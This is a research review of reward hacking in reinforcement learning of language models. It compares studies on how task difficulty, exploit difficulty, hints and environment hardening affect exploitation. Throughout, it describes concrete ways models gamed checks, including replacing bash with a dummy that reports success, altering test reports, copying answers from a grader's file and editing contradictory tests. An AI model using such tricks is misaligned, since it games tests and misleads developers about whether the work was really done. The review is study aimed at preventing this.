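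Stronger models can overcome much larger obstacles. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model near the end of capabilities-focused RL would decode a hint written in a deliberately obscure programming language and then exploit it. Experiments in 2022 varied RL agents' model size, training time and how finely they could act and observe, and found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. At some thresholds of capability, the true reward dropped sharply.

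### Patterns that are hard to produce

Some tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no simple automatic test. Developers may instead have a judge model score each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in this kind of scoring. Their reward was

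$$r = J + \alpha b,$$

where $J$ is the ordinary judge's score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen pattern in the answer and 0 if it does not. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.5, an answer with the pattern earns an extra half point regardless of its quality.

They tested four patterns, one at a time: particular words or phrases, a tone of blessing or good wishes, praise for the model's own answer, and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. They defined onset as the first step at which both the average bonus and the pattern's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They also asked Qwen3-4B for each pattern 300 times to measure how well it could produce the pattern on request.

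| Pattern | Success on request | Onset, instructions | Onset, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 100% | step 116 | step 91 |
| Tone | 98.7% | not reached | step 68 |
| Self-praise | 95% | step 478 | step 460 |
| Format | 66% | step 301 | not reached |

The format pattern was the hardest for the model to produce, and it spread more slowly than the others once it appeared. In every other run that reached onset, the pattern's share of answers rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The format pattern took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 did not speed this up. A model that often fails to produce a pattern cannot reliably receive the bonus for it, however large the bonus is.

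Success on request is therefore a promising measure for forecasting how fast an exploit will spread, though this evidence comes from one hard pattern in one dataset. It was a poor guide to when the exploit would first appear in training, perhaps because a model can do something easily when asked and still almost never do it unasked. Qwen3-4B could praise itself on request 95% of the time, but self-praise had the latest onset in both datasets. It could also adopt the rewarded tone almost every time it was asked, but that pattern never appeared during training on the instruction dataset.

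Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the timing by how often each pattern accompanied good answers in the first 60 training steps, measured as an odds ratio. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of poor answers contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. They found this same ratio for self-praise on the instruction dataset. A pattern with a low ratio tends to appear in answers that score badly for other reasons, so training discourages it even as the bonus encourages it. In each dataset, patterns with lower ratios had later onsets.

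Their follow-up runs with other values of $\alpha$ fit this explanation less well. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the rewarded words in medical answers had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the format pattern in the instruction dataset had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, the pattern with the lower ratio again appeared much earlier. The two datasets may not be comparable, or the format pattern may have appeared late because the model had trouble producing it.

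Onset came earlier with a larger bonus. For the rewarded words in medical answers, it came at step 133 with $\alpha = 0.3$, step 91 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and step 70 with $\alpha = 1.0$.

The researchers suggest that training never found the two patterns because answers that fit them are rare in those datasets, and that a longer run might have found them. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) partly supports this view, since rarer planted keywords took longer to exploit but no level of rarity proved safe.

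### Teaching models about exploits

An exploit also becomes easier to find if the model has read about it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this in 2025 to study how reward hacking affects a model's wider behaviour. They taught models about exploits before RL, either by describing them in the prompt or by training on synthetic documents about them.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems with three loopholes. A program could quit before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the test report so that every test appeared to pass.

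When the prompt described these exploits, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though the prompt also told them not to. The researchers also tried teaching the exploits through documents, training each model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers about them. Afterwards the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% before. Without a description in the prompt, the document-trained models used the exploits very rarely, while the original models never used them. RL then raised the exploit rate in both Olmo models but not in either GPT-OSS model. In runs where the researchers accidentally combined the documents with prompts describing the exploits, all four models learned to use them.

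These results suggest that a model can know about an exploit for a long time and rarely use it, and that RL can amplify even a very low starting rate of exploitation. They are weaker evidence on how much the documents helped. The comparison runs had the loopholes switched off, so they do not show how soon a model that wasn't trained on the documents would have found the exploits. Golechha and colleagues also had to change the training settings to encourage more exploration before the document-trained models learned to exploit. The difference between the model families is hard to interpret because the Olmo models started from versions without chat training, while the GPT-OSS models started from OpenAI's finished releases.

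In another test, they trained Olmo 7B with six system prompts, some encouraging exploitation and others discouraging it. The model learned to exploit under all six, soonest when prompted to. As with the leaked maths answers, changing how readily the model tried the exploit affected when it learned to exploit, but not whether it did.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a case in which exploitation barely increased. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest required only a particular phrase in a comment. One of the hardest required a program to alter its own inputs so that the checker would calculate the wrong expected answer. Each problem description contained clues to the exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

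EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of RL. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Even this slow learning may be overstated, because many of the apparent exploits in one run were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed incomplete tests.

EleutherAI then trained several models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. When it did not, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen used them in fewer than 5%.

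This is some of the clearest evidence for the rival view that models differ in their willingness to cheat. The two models were about equally able to find the exploits, so a difficulty gap based on ability would have predicted similar behaviour. A gap based on how often each model produces an exploit unasked would have predicted the difference, but only because that rate already reflects willingness. To forecast exploitation, an engineer probably needs to measure how often a model produces the exploit both when asked and when not asked. The asked rate may indicate how fast an exploit could spread, and the unasked rate how soon it is likely to appear in training.

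The comparison also shows that ranking model families by their tendency to exploit is unreliable. GPT-OSS learned to exploit from worked examples more readily than Qwen, but in Golechha and colleagues' experiments it did not learn to exploit from documents, while Olmo did.

In another 2026 training run, GPT-OSS 120B found its first exploits fairly easily, without being given documents or prompts about them. The coding environments contained many loopholes, and the researchers had designed one so that the model could not overwrite the tests or write special code for them. They expected it to have to reason about each problem to get around the tests. Instead, it learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success, which bypassed the tests.

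That exploit was probably harder to discover than a way to cheat on any single problem, but it had the advantage of working on every prompt. The designers had made the exploits they knew about more difficult, but one that took less effort remained.

### Whether hardening prevents exploitation

*Hardening* an environment means closing its loopholes or making them harder to reach. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested how hardening affected 13 already-trained models on jobs such as analysing logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs. One task was to find the identifiers of certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 took two because it found a file that the grader used and copied the identifiers from it.

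Thaman's hardened version restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading code, checked each step of the work and randomised intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading code reduced exploits the most of any single measure, by 41.5%, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

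The stable success rate suggests that models often exploited tasks they could have done honestly. When Thaman made the grader's file unavailable in the log task, o3 solved the task properly. In tasks like this one, the model was capable of the intended solution, but it took more work than the exploit. This may not be true of every exploit. Some of the exploiting runs would have failed Thaman's hidden checks anyway, so losing them would not lower the success rate.

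Thaman argues that hardening works by making exploits more complex, but removing the grader's file made the exploit that used it impossible. This matters for training because RL cannot reinforce an exploit that no longer exists, while a model may still find one that is only harder. Thaman's overall figures combine changes that make exploits harder with changes that remove them.

A model that is no longer being trained may give up on an exploit that training would eventually have taught it to use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game at six levels of difficulty, from an obvious file to an encrypted one in one of many folders. Exploit rates fell with each increase in difficulty, and two models exploited every time at the easiest level but never at any other. RL might have changed these results because it can reward a model for searching harder and reinforce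 a single lucky discovery.

Thaman did not train any models after hardening the environment, so the experiment cannot show whether exploitation would have returned. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless designers keep improving their evaluations. The training runs with leaked answers are consistent with this, since harder hints only delayed exploitation. But those hints were in plain view in the prompt, unlike most real exploits. In the rubric experiments, models never found two of the patterns during training, which shows that a delay can outlast a run. If a developer stops training at that point, the delay has the same effect as preventing the exploit.

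A developer could rely on this only if the exploit were very rare. In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, the model makes 128,000 attempts. Keeping the chance of even one exploit below 5% would require a probability below about one in 2.5 million per attempt. Larger runs need a lower rate, and Deng and colleagues found that using more rollouts per prompt can make exploitation start sooner. The requirement is stricter than necessary in one respect, because training may not reinforce a single exploit enough for it to spread.

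Confirming such a low rate by ordinary testing is impractical. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2.5 million, a developer would need about 7.5 million attempts without an exploit, far more than in the training run. Importance sampling can reduce this number by making rare behaviour more common and correcting for the change, but in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* such estimates understated exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training. The rate may also rise during training, since a model that becomes a better programmer may become better at finding loopholes.

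Closing the easy loopholes might still protect against the harder ones that remain, if models first learn to exploit loopholes from the easy ones. In EleutherAI's experiment, training GPT-OSS on one set of exploits made it more likely to use others it had not seen. However, EleutherAI trained the model directly on examples, and the two sets did not differ systematically in difficulty. EleutherAI built its coding problems partly to test what happens in RL when a developer removes only the easy exploits, but it had not yet run that experiment.

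## Training experiments that vary how hard the intended task is

Researchers can make the intended task easier or harder, while leaving the exploit unchanged, to test whether the task's difficulty affects how often a model exploits a loophole. In a coding study, easier problems reduced exploitation. In a writing study, however, a model learned the exploit sooner on very easy tasks than on moderately hard ones.

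### Easier coding problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. They used the same loophole and reward as Deng and colleagues, so a fake run_tests() earned as much reward as a correct solution.

Wong and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times before training, then used the results to build three training sets of 992 problems. The hard set excluded every problem the model had solved on all 16 attempts, the medium set was a random sample, and the easy set contained the easiest problems. The model's average solve rate at the start was 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. Each run used GRPO for 400 steps of 256 rollouts, and the researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

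A run counted as exploiting if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions. All ten runs on the hard set met this criterion, as did six of ten on the easy set. With so few runs, this difference is only suggestive. If the choice of set made no difference, all four runs that didn't exploit would still fall in the easy group about 4% of the time. Exploits also overtook correct solutions about 70 steps later on average on the easy set, though that average may include runs in which a monitor penalised exploits.

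The easier problems seem to have limited exploitation, not just delayed it. With the leaked maths answers, every run ended in exploitation, however hard the hint was. But when Wong and colleagues continued their easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, exploit rates barely changed. They lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, so the extra steps may have changed the model little if the rate was already near its minimum. However, the plain-gradient equations for a single prompt also predict lasting protection when correct solutions start out much more common than the exploit.

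Wong and colleagues tested the trained models, with the loophole closed, on 238 other problems selected by the same rule as the hard set. Models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of these problems than models trained on the hard set, and the gain appeared even in runs that ended in exploitation. The researchers suggest that a supply of correct solutions limits how much programming ability a model loses once it starts to exploit.

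They explain the lower exploit rate in a similar way. Correct solutions raise a group's average reward, so an exploit in the same group gets a smaller advantage. Another of their experiments casts some doubt on whether this effect is enough to explain the lower rate. They gave partial credit for each test passed, which also raises the group average. The first 50 exploits in each run did get smaller advantages, but exploitation became established only slightly later, and the difference was not statistically significant.

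The three averages make it possible to estimate what changed between the sets. Suppose that Wong and colleagues drew all three from one pool, made up of the 992 problems in the hard set and $m$ problems that the model always solved. For the pool to have the medium set's average of 38%,

$$\frac{0.20\times 992+m}{992+m}=0.38,$$

so $m$ is about 290 and the pool has about 1,280 problems. The easy set leaves out the hardest 290 or so. Yet one attempt at every problem in the easy set would yield about 486 correct solutions on average, as many as one attempt at every problem in the pool. The model must therefore have almost never solved the problems left out.

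On this estimate, the hard and easy sets share about 700 problems, which the model solved 28% of the time on average. The sets differ only in their other 290 problems. The model almost never solved the ones in the hard set and always solved the ones in the easy set. GRPO gives a lone exploit its largest advantage on problems the model almost never solves, so the easy set lacked the problems on which training reinforces the exploit most strongly.

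If this is why the easy set helped, a developer could get much of the benefit by dropping the problems that the model never solves, without adding any easy ones. The model learns nothing about how to solve those problems until it first succeeds. Deng and colleagues offer a related explanation for why exploitation began earlier when easy problems came first, which is that correct solutions become rare once training reaches the hard problems.

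### A planted keyword

The AI company Prime Intellect studied a much simpler exploit. It trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, to write short pieces of prose. In the standard task, the prompt listed nine rules that a program could check. For example, a piece on the benefits of exercise had to be exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words each, contain no commas or capital letters, and use the word "energy" at least twice.

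The visible reward $v$ was the share of the rules that the response met. A hidden reward $h$ was 1 if the response contained the word "silver" and 0 if it did not, and nothing in the prompt mentioned it. The training reward was

$$r=(1-w)v+wh,$$

where $w$ is a weight whose value Prime Intellect does not give. Each run lasted 100 steps of 128 rollouts. Prime Intellect measured how many steps it took for half the responses to contain the word, and reports one figure for each condition, with no repeated runs.

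It first varied how rare the exploit was by rewarding a different word in each run. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest and contained no rules.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

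Rarer words took longer. Prime Intellect says that each doubling of the starting frequency saves three to five steps above 1%, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The table does not support the claim about frequencies below 1%, because "copper" was only about twice as common as "Tuesday" but took at least 55 fewer steps.

The low frequencies are too uncertain to determine the shape of the curve. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The company also concludes that no exploit is too rare for RL to find, but its rarest word would have appeared about once every five steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about an exploit that appears once in a million rollouts.

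Besides being rare, "Tuesday" was probably harder to use than "copper", which may also have slowed learning. A weekday has no natural place in a story about an ancient forest, and the model began to write different stories that could include one. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Rewarding "copper" changed the frequency of the other words very little, since a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a fairy tale.

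### Easy, moderate and impossible writing tasks

Prime Intellect then went back to "silver" and the writing rules, and changed how hard the visible reward was to earn while keeping the prompts the same. In some runs, only one or seven of the nine rules counted toward the visible reward. In others, the model had to meet every rule, or any one of them, to earn it.

| Visible reward | How it behaved | Steps to 50% "silver" |
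|---|---|---|
| Must meet all nine rules | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must meet any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest when the model could not earn the visible reward and slowest when it could gradually increase that reward. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the task and the keyword compete for the limited information each training step carries about which rollouts were better. If the visible reward is the same for every rollout, only the keyword distinguishes them. Prime Intellect concludes that tasks of moderate difficulty are the most robust to reward hacking.

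The evidence for that conclusion is thin. On the nine-rule task, the keyword took over after 58 steps, only seven later than on the task in which meeting any one rule was enough. In a separate experiment on system messages, a run with no message took 64 steps. If its other settings matched those of the nine-rule run, then runs with the same settings can differ by six steps, and the seven-step gap may be chance. The claim that moderate difficulty protects against gaming therefore depends mostly on the single run that took 77 steps. Prime Intellect's explanation also does not account for the order of the two moderate tasks. The visible reward improved more on the nine-rule task (by 0.28, against 0.18), yet the keyword took over sooner.

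Prime Intellect tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against using the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the model learned to include the word more readily than before. The company's explanation is that the rule made the visible reward harder to improve, since so many common words contain a "v", and that the model followed the hidden reward once the visible one stopped rising.

The new rule may also have been too weak. If it was one of ten rules with equal weight, a response that broke it by using "silver" lost $(1-w)/10$ of visible reward and gained $w$ of hidden reward. Using the word would then increase total reward whenever $w$ was above 1/11, or about 9%. A response that contained "every" or "have" had already broken the rule, so adding "silver" lost no more visible reward. A developer who wants to block an exploit with an extra rule should check that the model can follow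 the rule and that breaking it loses more reward than the exploit gains.

The system messages also had surprising effects. In the 1B model, the exploit took over at step 41 instead of step 64 when a message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when a message permitted it to "optimize for any scoring patterns". In the 3B model, the ban on metals moved the takeover from step 66 to step 53, but with the permissive message the exploit did not take over within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes small models more likely to produce related words, even in an instruction not to write about them. If so, the ban made the exploit easier to find without changing the difficulty of the task. Counting how often the model produced "silver" under each version of the prompt before training would have tested this.

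Prime Intellect also checked whether the variance of the hidden reward within each group could signal the takeover. The word's frequency rose from near zero to about one half in roughly 20 steps, and the variance peaked within two steps of that point. But a yes-or-no reward with frequency $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half, so the peak comes too late to be a warning. The start of the rise in variance would be more useful.

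### Why a flat task might speed up the keyword

The keyword runs probably did not use GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. That division would explain the three fastest runs well, because it magnifies a minor reward when the main one barely varies. But Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, part of the documentation for its training software, gives the default advantage as the reward minus the group average, without the division. A later version of the documentation has the same default. The keyword study does not specify which advantage it used, so a custom setting remains possible.

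Without the division, the hidden reward contributes $w(h-\bar h)$ to a rollout's advantage, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. This contribution is the same whether or not the visible reward varies, so something else must cause the speed-up.

One possible source is a filter that drops rollouts with zero advantage. Prime Intellect's software applies one by default after it has assembled a batch, according to *Advanced Configurations*, a guide to the company's hosted training service. When the visible reward is flat and no response in a group contains "silver", all the group's rewards are equal, so the filter removes it. If only one group in 16 contains the word, that group makes up the whole update instead of a sixteenth of it. If the keyword runs used this filter, it would have had much the same effect as dividing by the standard deviation.

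Another possibility is that using "silver" lowered the visible reward in the two slower runs. Adding a word is very unlikely to lower that reward when meeting any one rule is enough, or when the model fails the full list anyway. Under an averaged reward it can, for instance by making a sentence too long. The model may have been slowest to adopt the keyword where using it most hurt performance on the task, and whether that performance was still improving may not have mattered.

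### Bonuses and substitutes

The two studies use different kinds of exploit, which may explain why their results on very easy tasks appear to conflict. A model can add the keyword to a response that already meets every rule and earn extra reward. The fake test function replaces solving the problem, and a model that uses it earns no more reward than one that writes a correct program.

Suppose that exploits are still rare, that all the programs compile and that the model solves a problem with probability $s$. The average reward in the coding task is then $0.5+3s$, and an exploit beats it by

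$$3.5-(0.5+3s)=3(1-s).$$

The exploit's lead is 3 points on an impossible problem, 2.4 at a solve rate of 20%, about 1.5 at 49%, and zero on a problem the model always solves. The keyword's lead is $w$, regardless of how well the model does the task.

Making problems easier should therefore keep reducing the reinforcement of a substitute until the model solves every problem and has nothing left to learn from them. Easier problems don't protect against a bonus in this way, such as the flattering tone or rewarded phrases that a model might add to a good answer. The claim that moderate difficulty protects best can hold only for bonuses. The distinction between substitutes and bonuses can blur in practice, because a length penalty gives a small bonus to any substitute that is shorter than a real solution.

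Wong and colleagues' results are compatible with the keyword study because, even on their easy set, the model had room to improve on most problems. It failed about half of its attempts on that set at the start.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on whether models turn to an exploit when they stop improving. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could also earn the reward by changing the target or rewriting the file that checked the answer, so the exploit was a substitute for solving the puzzle. Of eight models that went straight into RL, two learned to exploit and the others got better at the puzzle.

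Other models learned to exploit after fine-tuning on examples that included a few cheats. Across both sets of runs, some models stopped improving at the puzzle and then started using the exploit, as the competition account would predict. Others had been solving the puzzle correctly but switched to the exploit, as Geodesic's model predicts when an exploit is more reliable than honest work. The runs only show how different models behaved on one task, so they cannot establish that the plateau caused the exploitation.

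### Which quantity predicts exploitation

These experiments suggest three possible predictors: the solve rate before training, the room left for improvement, and the difficulty gap. Room for improvement needs a definition, because an impossible task leaves a lot of room that the model cannot use. For a pass-or-fail task, a reasonable measure is the variance of the honest reward, $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the solve rate. It is highest when the model solves a problem half the time and zero when it always or never does.

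By this measure, room for improvement explains the coding results poorly. If the estimate of the sets' contents is right, nearly all of the room in both the hard and the easy set came from the 700 problems they shared, so the two sets offered the model about the same amount to learn. Exploitation still differed between them. Wong and colleagues also report that the average solve rate was about 35% when exploitation began. That is well above the hard set's starting rate of 20%, so steady progress on the task had not prevented the exploit.

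The solve rate before training ranks the hard and easy coding sets correctly, but it cannot explain why, on a single writing task, some words took over in 11 steps and others needed 45 or more. A forecast also needs to account for how hard the exploit is, which the difficulty gap does. For substitutes, the gap therefore has the best support of the three, and the solve rate is a reasonable stand-in for comparing problem sets that contain the same loophole. The support is indirect, because no experiment here varied both difficulties at once. An average solve rate can also mislead, and the share of problems that the model never solves may be a better measure.

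The ranking is different for bonuses. The gap was smallest on the writing tasks that the model could do perfectly from the start, yet "silver" spread faster there than on the moderate tasks. This does not refute the gap hypothesis, which assumes that the exploit and the intended solution earn about the same reward. Of the three predictors, only room for improvement groups the saturated and impossible tasks together, and the evidence for that grouping is five runs that nobody has repeated.

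A coding experiment could separate the predictors with a few comparisons. One would use two problem sets with the same average solve rate of 50%. The model would solve every problem in the first set about half the time, while in the second it would always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. The model should exploit both sets to a similar degree if the average solve rate matters, but exploit the second set more if room for improvement matters. The advantage calculation also implies more exploitation in the second set, because only an exploit can earn reward on the problems the model never solves.

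Another comparison would keep the solve rate at 20% and make the exploit ten times rarer, for instance by changing how the prompt refers to the test function. Exploitation should fall if it depends on the gap, but stay the same if it depends only on the solve rate. A further set, with a solve rate of 2% and the rarer exploit, would restore the original ratio of solutions to exploits and test whether that ratio is the right way to express the gap.

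The last comparison would train models on two sets of problems, one with a solve rate of 50% and one with 95%, each with and without a small extra reward for the exploit. If the distinction between bonuses and substitutes is correct, the easier set should be safer only without the extra reward. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, so ten seeds of one condition would take about 100 GPU-hours. Detecting a smaller effect than theirs would require more seeds, since ten left some doubt about a difference as large as 100% versus 60%.

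## Whether trained models cheat more on harder tasks

Training experiments show which behaviour a reward reinforces. A finished model's weights no longer change, so its exploit rate on a test depends on what it has already learned and what happens during the attempt. The difficulty gap could therefore matter during training but not afterwards, or the reverse. A model may learn an exploit on hard problems but use it on easy ones too by the end of training, so that difficulty no longer predicts where it uses the exploit. Or a model might learn an exploit however easy its training problems were, and afterwards use it only when stuck.

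### Games and terminal tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with an added mock file system and planted exploits, set up so that software can record each time a model uses one. One experiment varied the difficulty of three games over five levels. It cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 random moves. Five models played each game ten times at each level. They could cheat by opening a file that held the solution or by using a bug in the game's code.

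Exploit rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. With ten runs per combination, an observed rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step in it. The gap between the intended and shortcut solutions can widen quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the bug let a player put a large disk on a smaller one, which cut the shortest solution from 7 moves to 5 with three disks and from 127 to 13 with seven.

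Hiding the Wordle solution more thoroughly lowered the exploit rate in the same researchers' other experiment, so the difficulty of the intended solution and the difficulty of the shortcut each had the expected effect. The researchers didn't vary both together, so it is unclear whether the gap between them matters or whether each acts separately.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found a similar pattern in more realistic work. They took the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of coding and command-line skills, and added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests. Opening either one counted as an exploit. They graded the tasks by how long models took to solve them legitimately. Forty tasks took up to 5 minutes, 27 took between 5 and 15, and 22 took longer or were not solved by any model. Five agents were tested, all warned that the environment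 might contain an unintended way to solve the task, and they used exploits more often on the harder tasks.

Solving time is a loose measure of difficulty, since it includes waiting for programs to compile or models to train. A bigger problem is that harder tasks usually require longer runs, which give a model more chances to cheat. A model with a fixed 2% chance of cheating at each step would cheat at least once in 18% of ten-step runs and 55% of forty-step runs, even though difficulty doesn't affect its chance of cheating at any step.

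Thaman's benchmark allows a rough check on this. Each task had a standard version and a hard version with more data, added decoys, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same available exploits. The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models exploited more on the hard versions. The last column below gives an estimate of each model's exploit rate on the hard versions if its chance of exploiting per tool call had not changed, using $1-(1-p)^{23/12}$, where $p$ is its rate on the standard versions.

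| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Longer runs could explain the whole increase in the models that exploited most, but they cannot explain it in the models that rarely exploited the standard tasks. The increases in those models are small, however, and Thaman notes that they are not individually significant. Thaman concludes that safety training suppresses exploitation only up to some threshold of complexity, but comparing two levels of difficulty can only show that exploitation increased, not that there is a threshold.

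### When honest success is impossible

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the intended solution fail by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. For instance, a test might expect 3 where the specification implies 2. They told models to follow the specification, so any program that passed had cheated. With one altered value per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks set in large code repositories but on only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems.

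These rates depend heavily on which actions the model treats as allowed. On self-contained problems with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the repository tasks, an option to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids obviously impossible tasks because an agent may treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it.

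Zhong and colleagues expected models to cheat more on tasks that had been harder in the original benchmark, but found that they cheated less. This is not clear evidence against the difficulty gap, because the intended solution is equally impossible on all of these tasks, so only the exploit's difficulty can vary. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat on it. That explanation fits programs that special-case a bad test while passing all the others, but it is less convincing when the model edits the test itself, which takes little understanding and was the Claude models' usual method.

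Models do not always cheat when a task is impossible. Roth and colleagues found that four 2026 models cheated on 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks they tried. On a different set of impossible coding tasks, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recorded no cheating by Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240 episodes, while three other models cheated in 264 of 360.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that more reasoning weakly increased exploitation. One might expect the opposite, since more time to reason should make a task easier. Across eight settings, all six models they tested exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude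 models exploited at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot.

In several of these settings, however, the model could not succeed honestly, however much it reasoned. In one, it had to reach a sales quota, but the only valid sale left it about $15,000 short. Extra reasoning could still help it find a way around the intended solution. The coding settings also included a wrong test, and the exploit worked only if the program also passed all the correct tests. This may be why the easy coding problems had one of the highest exploit rates in the suite.

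### More data and no signal

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, varied the difficulty of honest work by varying the amount of data. Seven agents built models to predict a target from 50 features and tried to improve their score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, every public test row had four closely related rows in the training data. Copying the targets from those rows gave a high public score but failed on a hidden test set, whose rows had no such matches. Across all three tasks, the exploit rate was 70.7% with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000.

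Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest signal easier to fit, and the way they built the data supports this. With 100 rows there are 20 groups of relatives, so an honest regression has about 20 distinct examples to estimate 50 coefficients from. With 10,000 rows it has about 2,000 examples. But in one of the two tasks, where an identifier linked the relatives, the exploit rate did not fall as the data grew. Prasad and colleagues think agents kept taking that shortcut because it was still the easiest way to get a high score.

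The shortage of examples also affects the measurement. A regression fitted to 20 groups will tend to reproduce those groups' targets, so it will do well on the public test and badly on the hidden one even if the agent did not intend to cheat. The language models that judged the runs could count this gap as reward hacking. Some of the fall from 70.7% may therefore come from unintentional overfitting at the smallest size.

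In the remaining task, the labels were coin flips and no honest method could beat 50% accuracy. The exploitation rate was 16.3%, against 82.5% and 72.5% for the other two tasks, though it should have been the highest if impossibility drove exploitation. But this task also required a different exploit. An agent had to fit the public test labels, by reading them or by trying many predictions against the public score, and its instructions forbade using the labels except through the scoring program. Agents often read the labels anyway and used them to choose between candidate models, but the judges did not count this unless the leak carried over into the submission. The judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others, with one finding exploits in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

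More data makes this exploit harder while leaving the honest task impossible. The smallest dataset has 20 public test labels, and the best of 50 sets of random guesses would get at least 14 of them right about 95% of the time. With 20,000 labels, the best of 50 would get only about 51% of them right. The 16.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that agents stay honest when a task is impossible.

### Comparing models on a fixed benchmark

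If models do cheat more on tasks they find hard, a fixed benchmark can make a stronger model look more honest than it is. Suppose two models both exploit 2% of the tasks they can solve and 20% of those they can't. If one can solve half of the benchmark and the other 90%, their exploit rates will be 11% and 3.8%, even though they behave the same way on tasks they find equally hard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer an effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training and prompting, and the benchmarks differ in their tasks.

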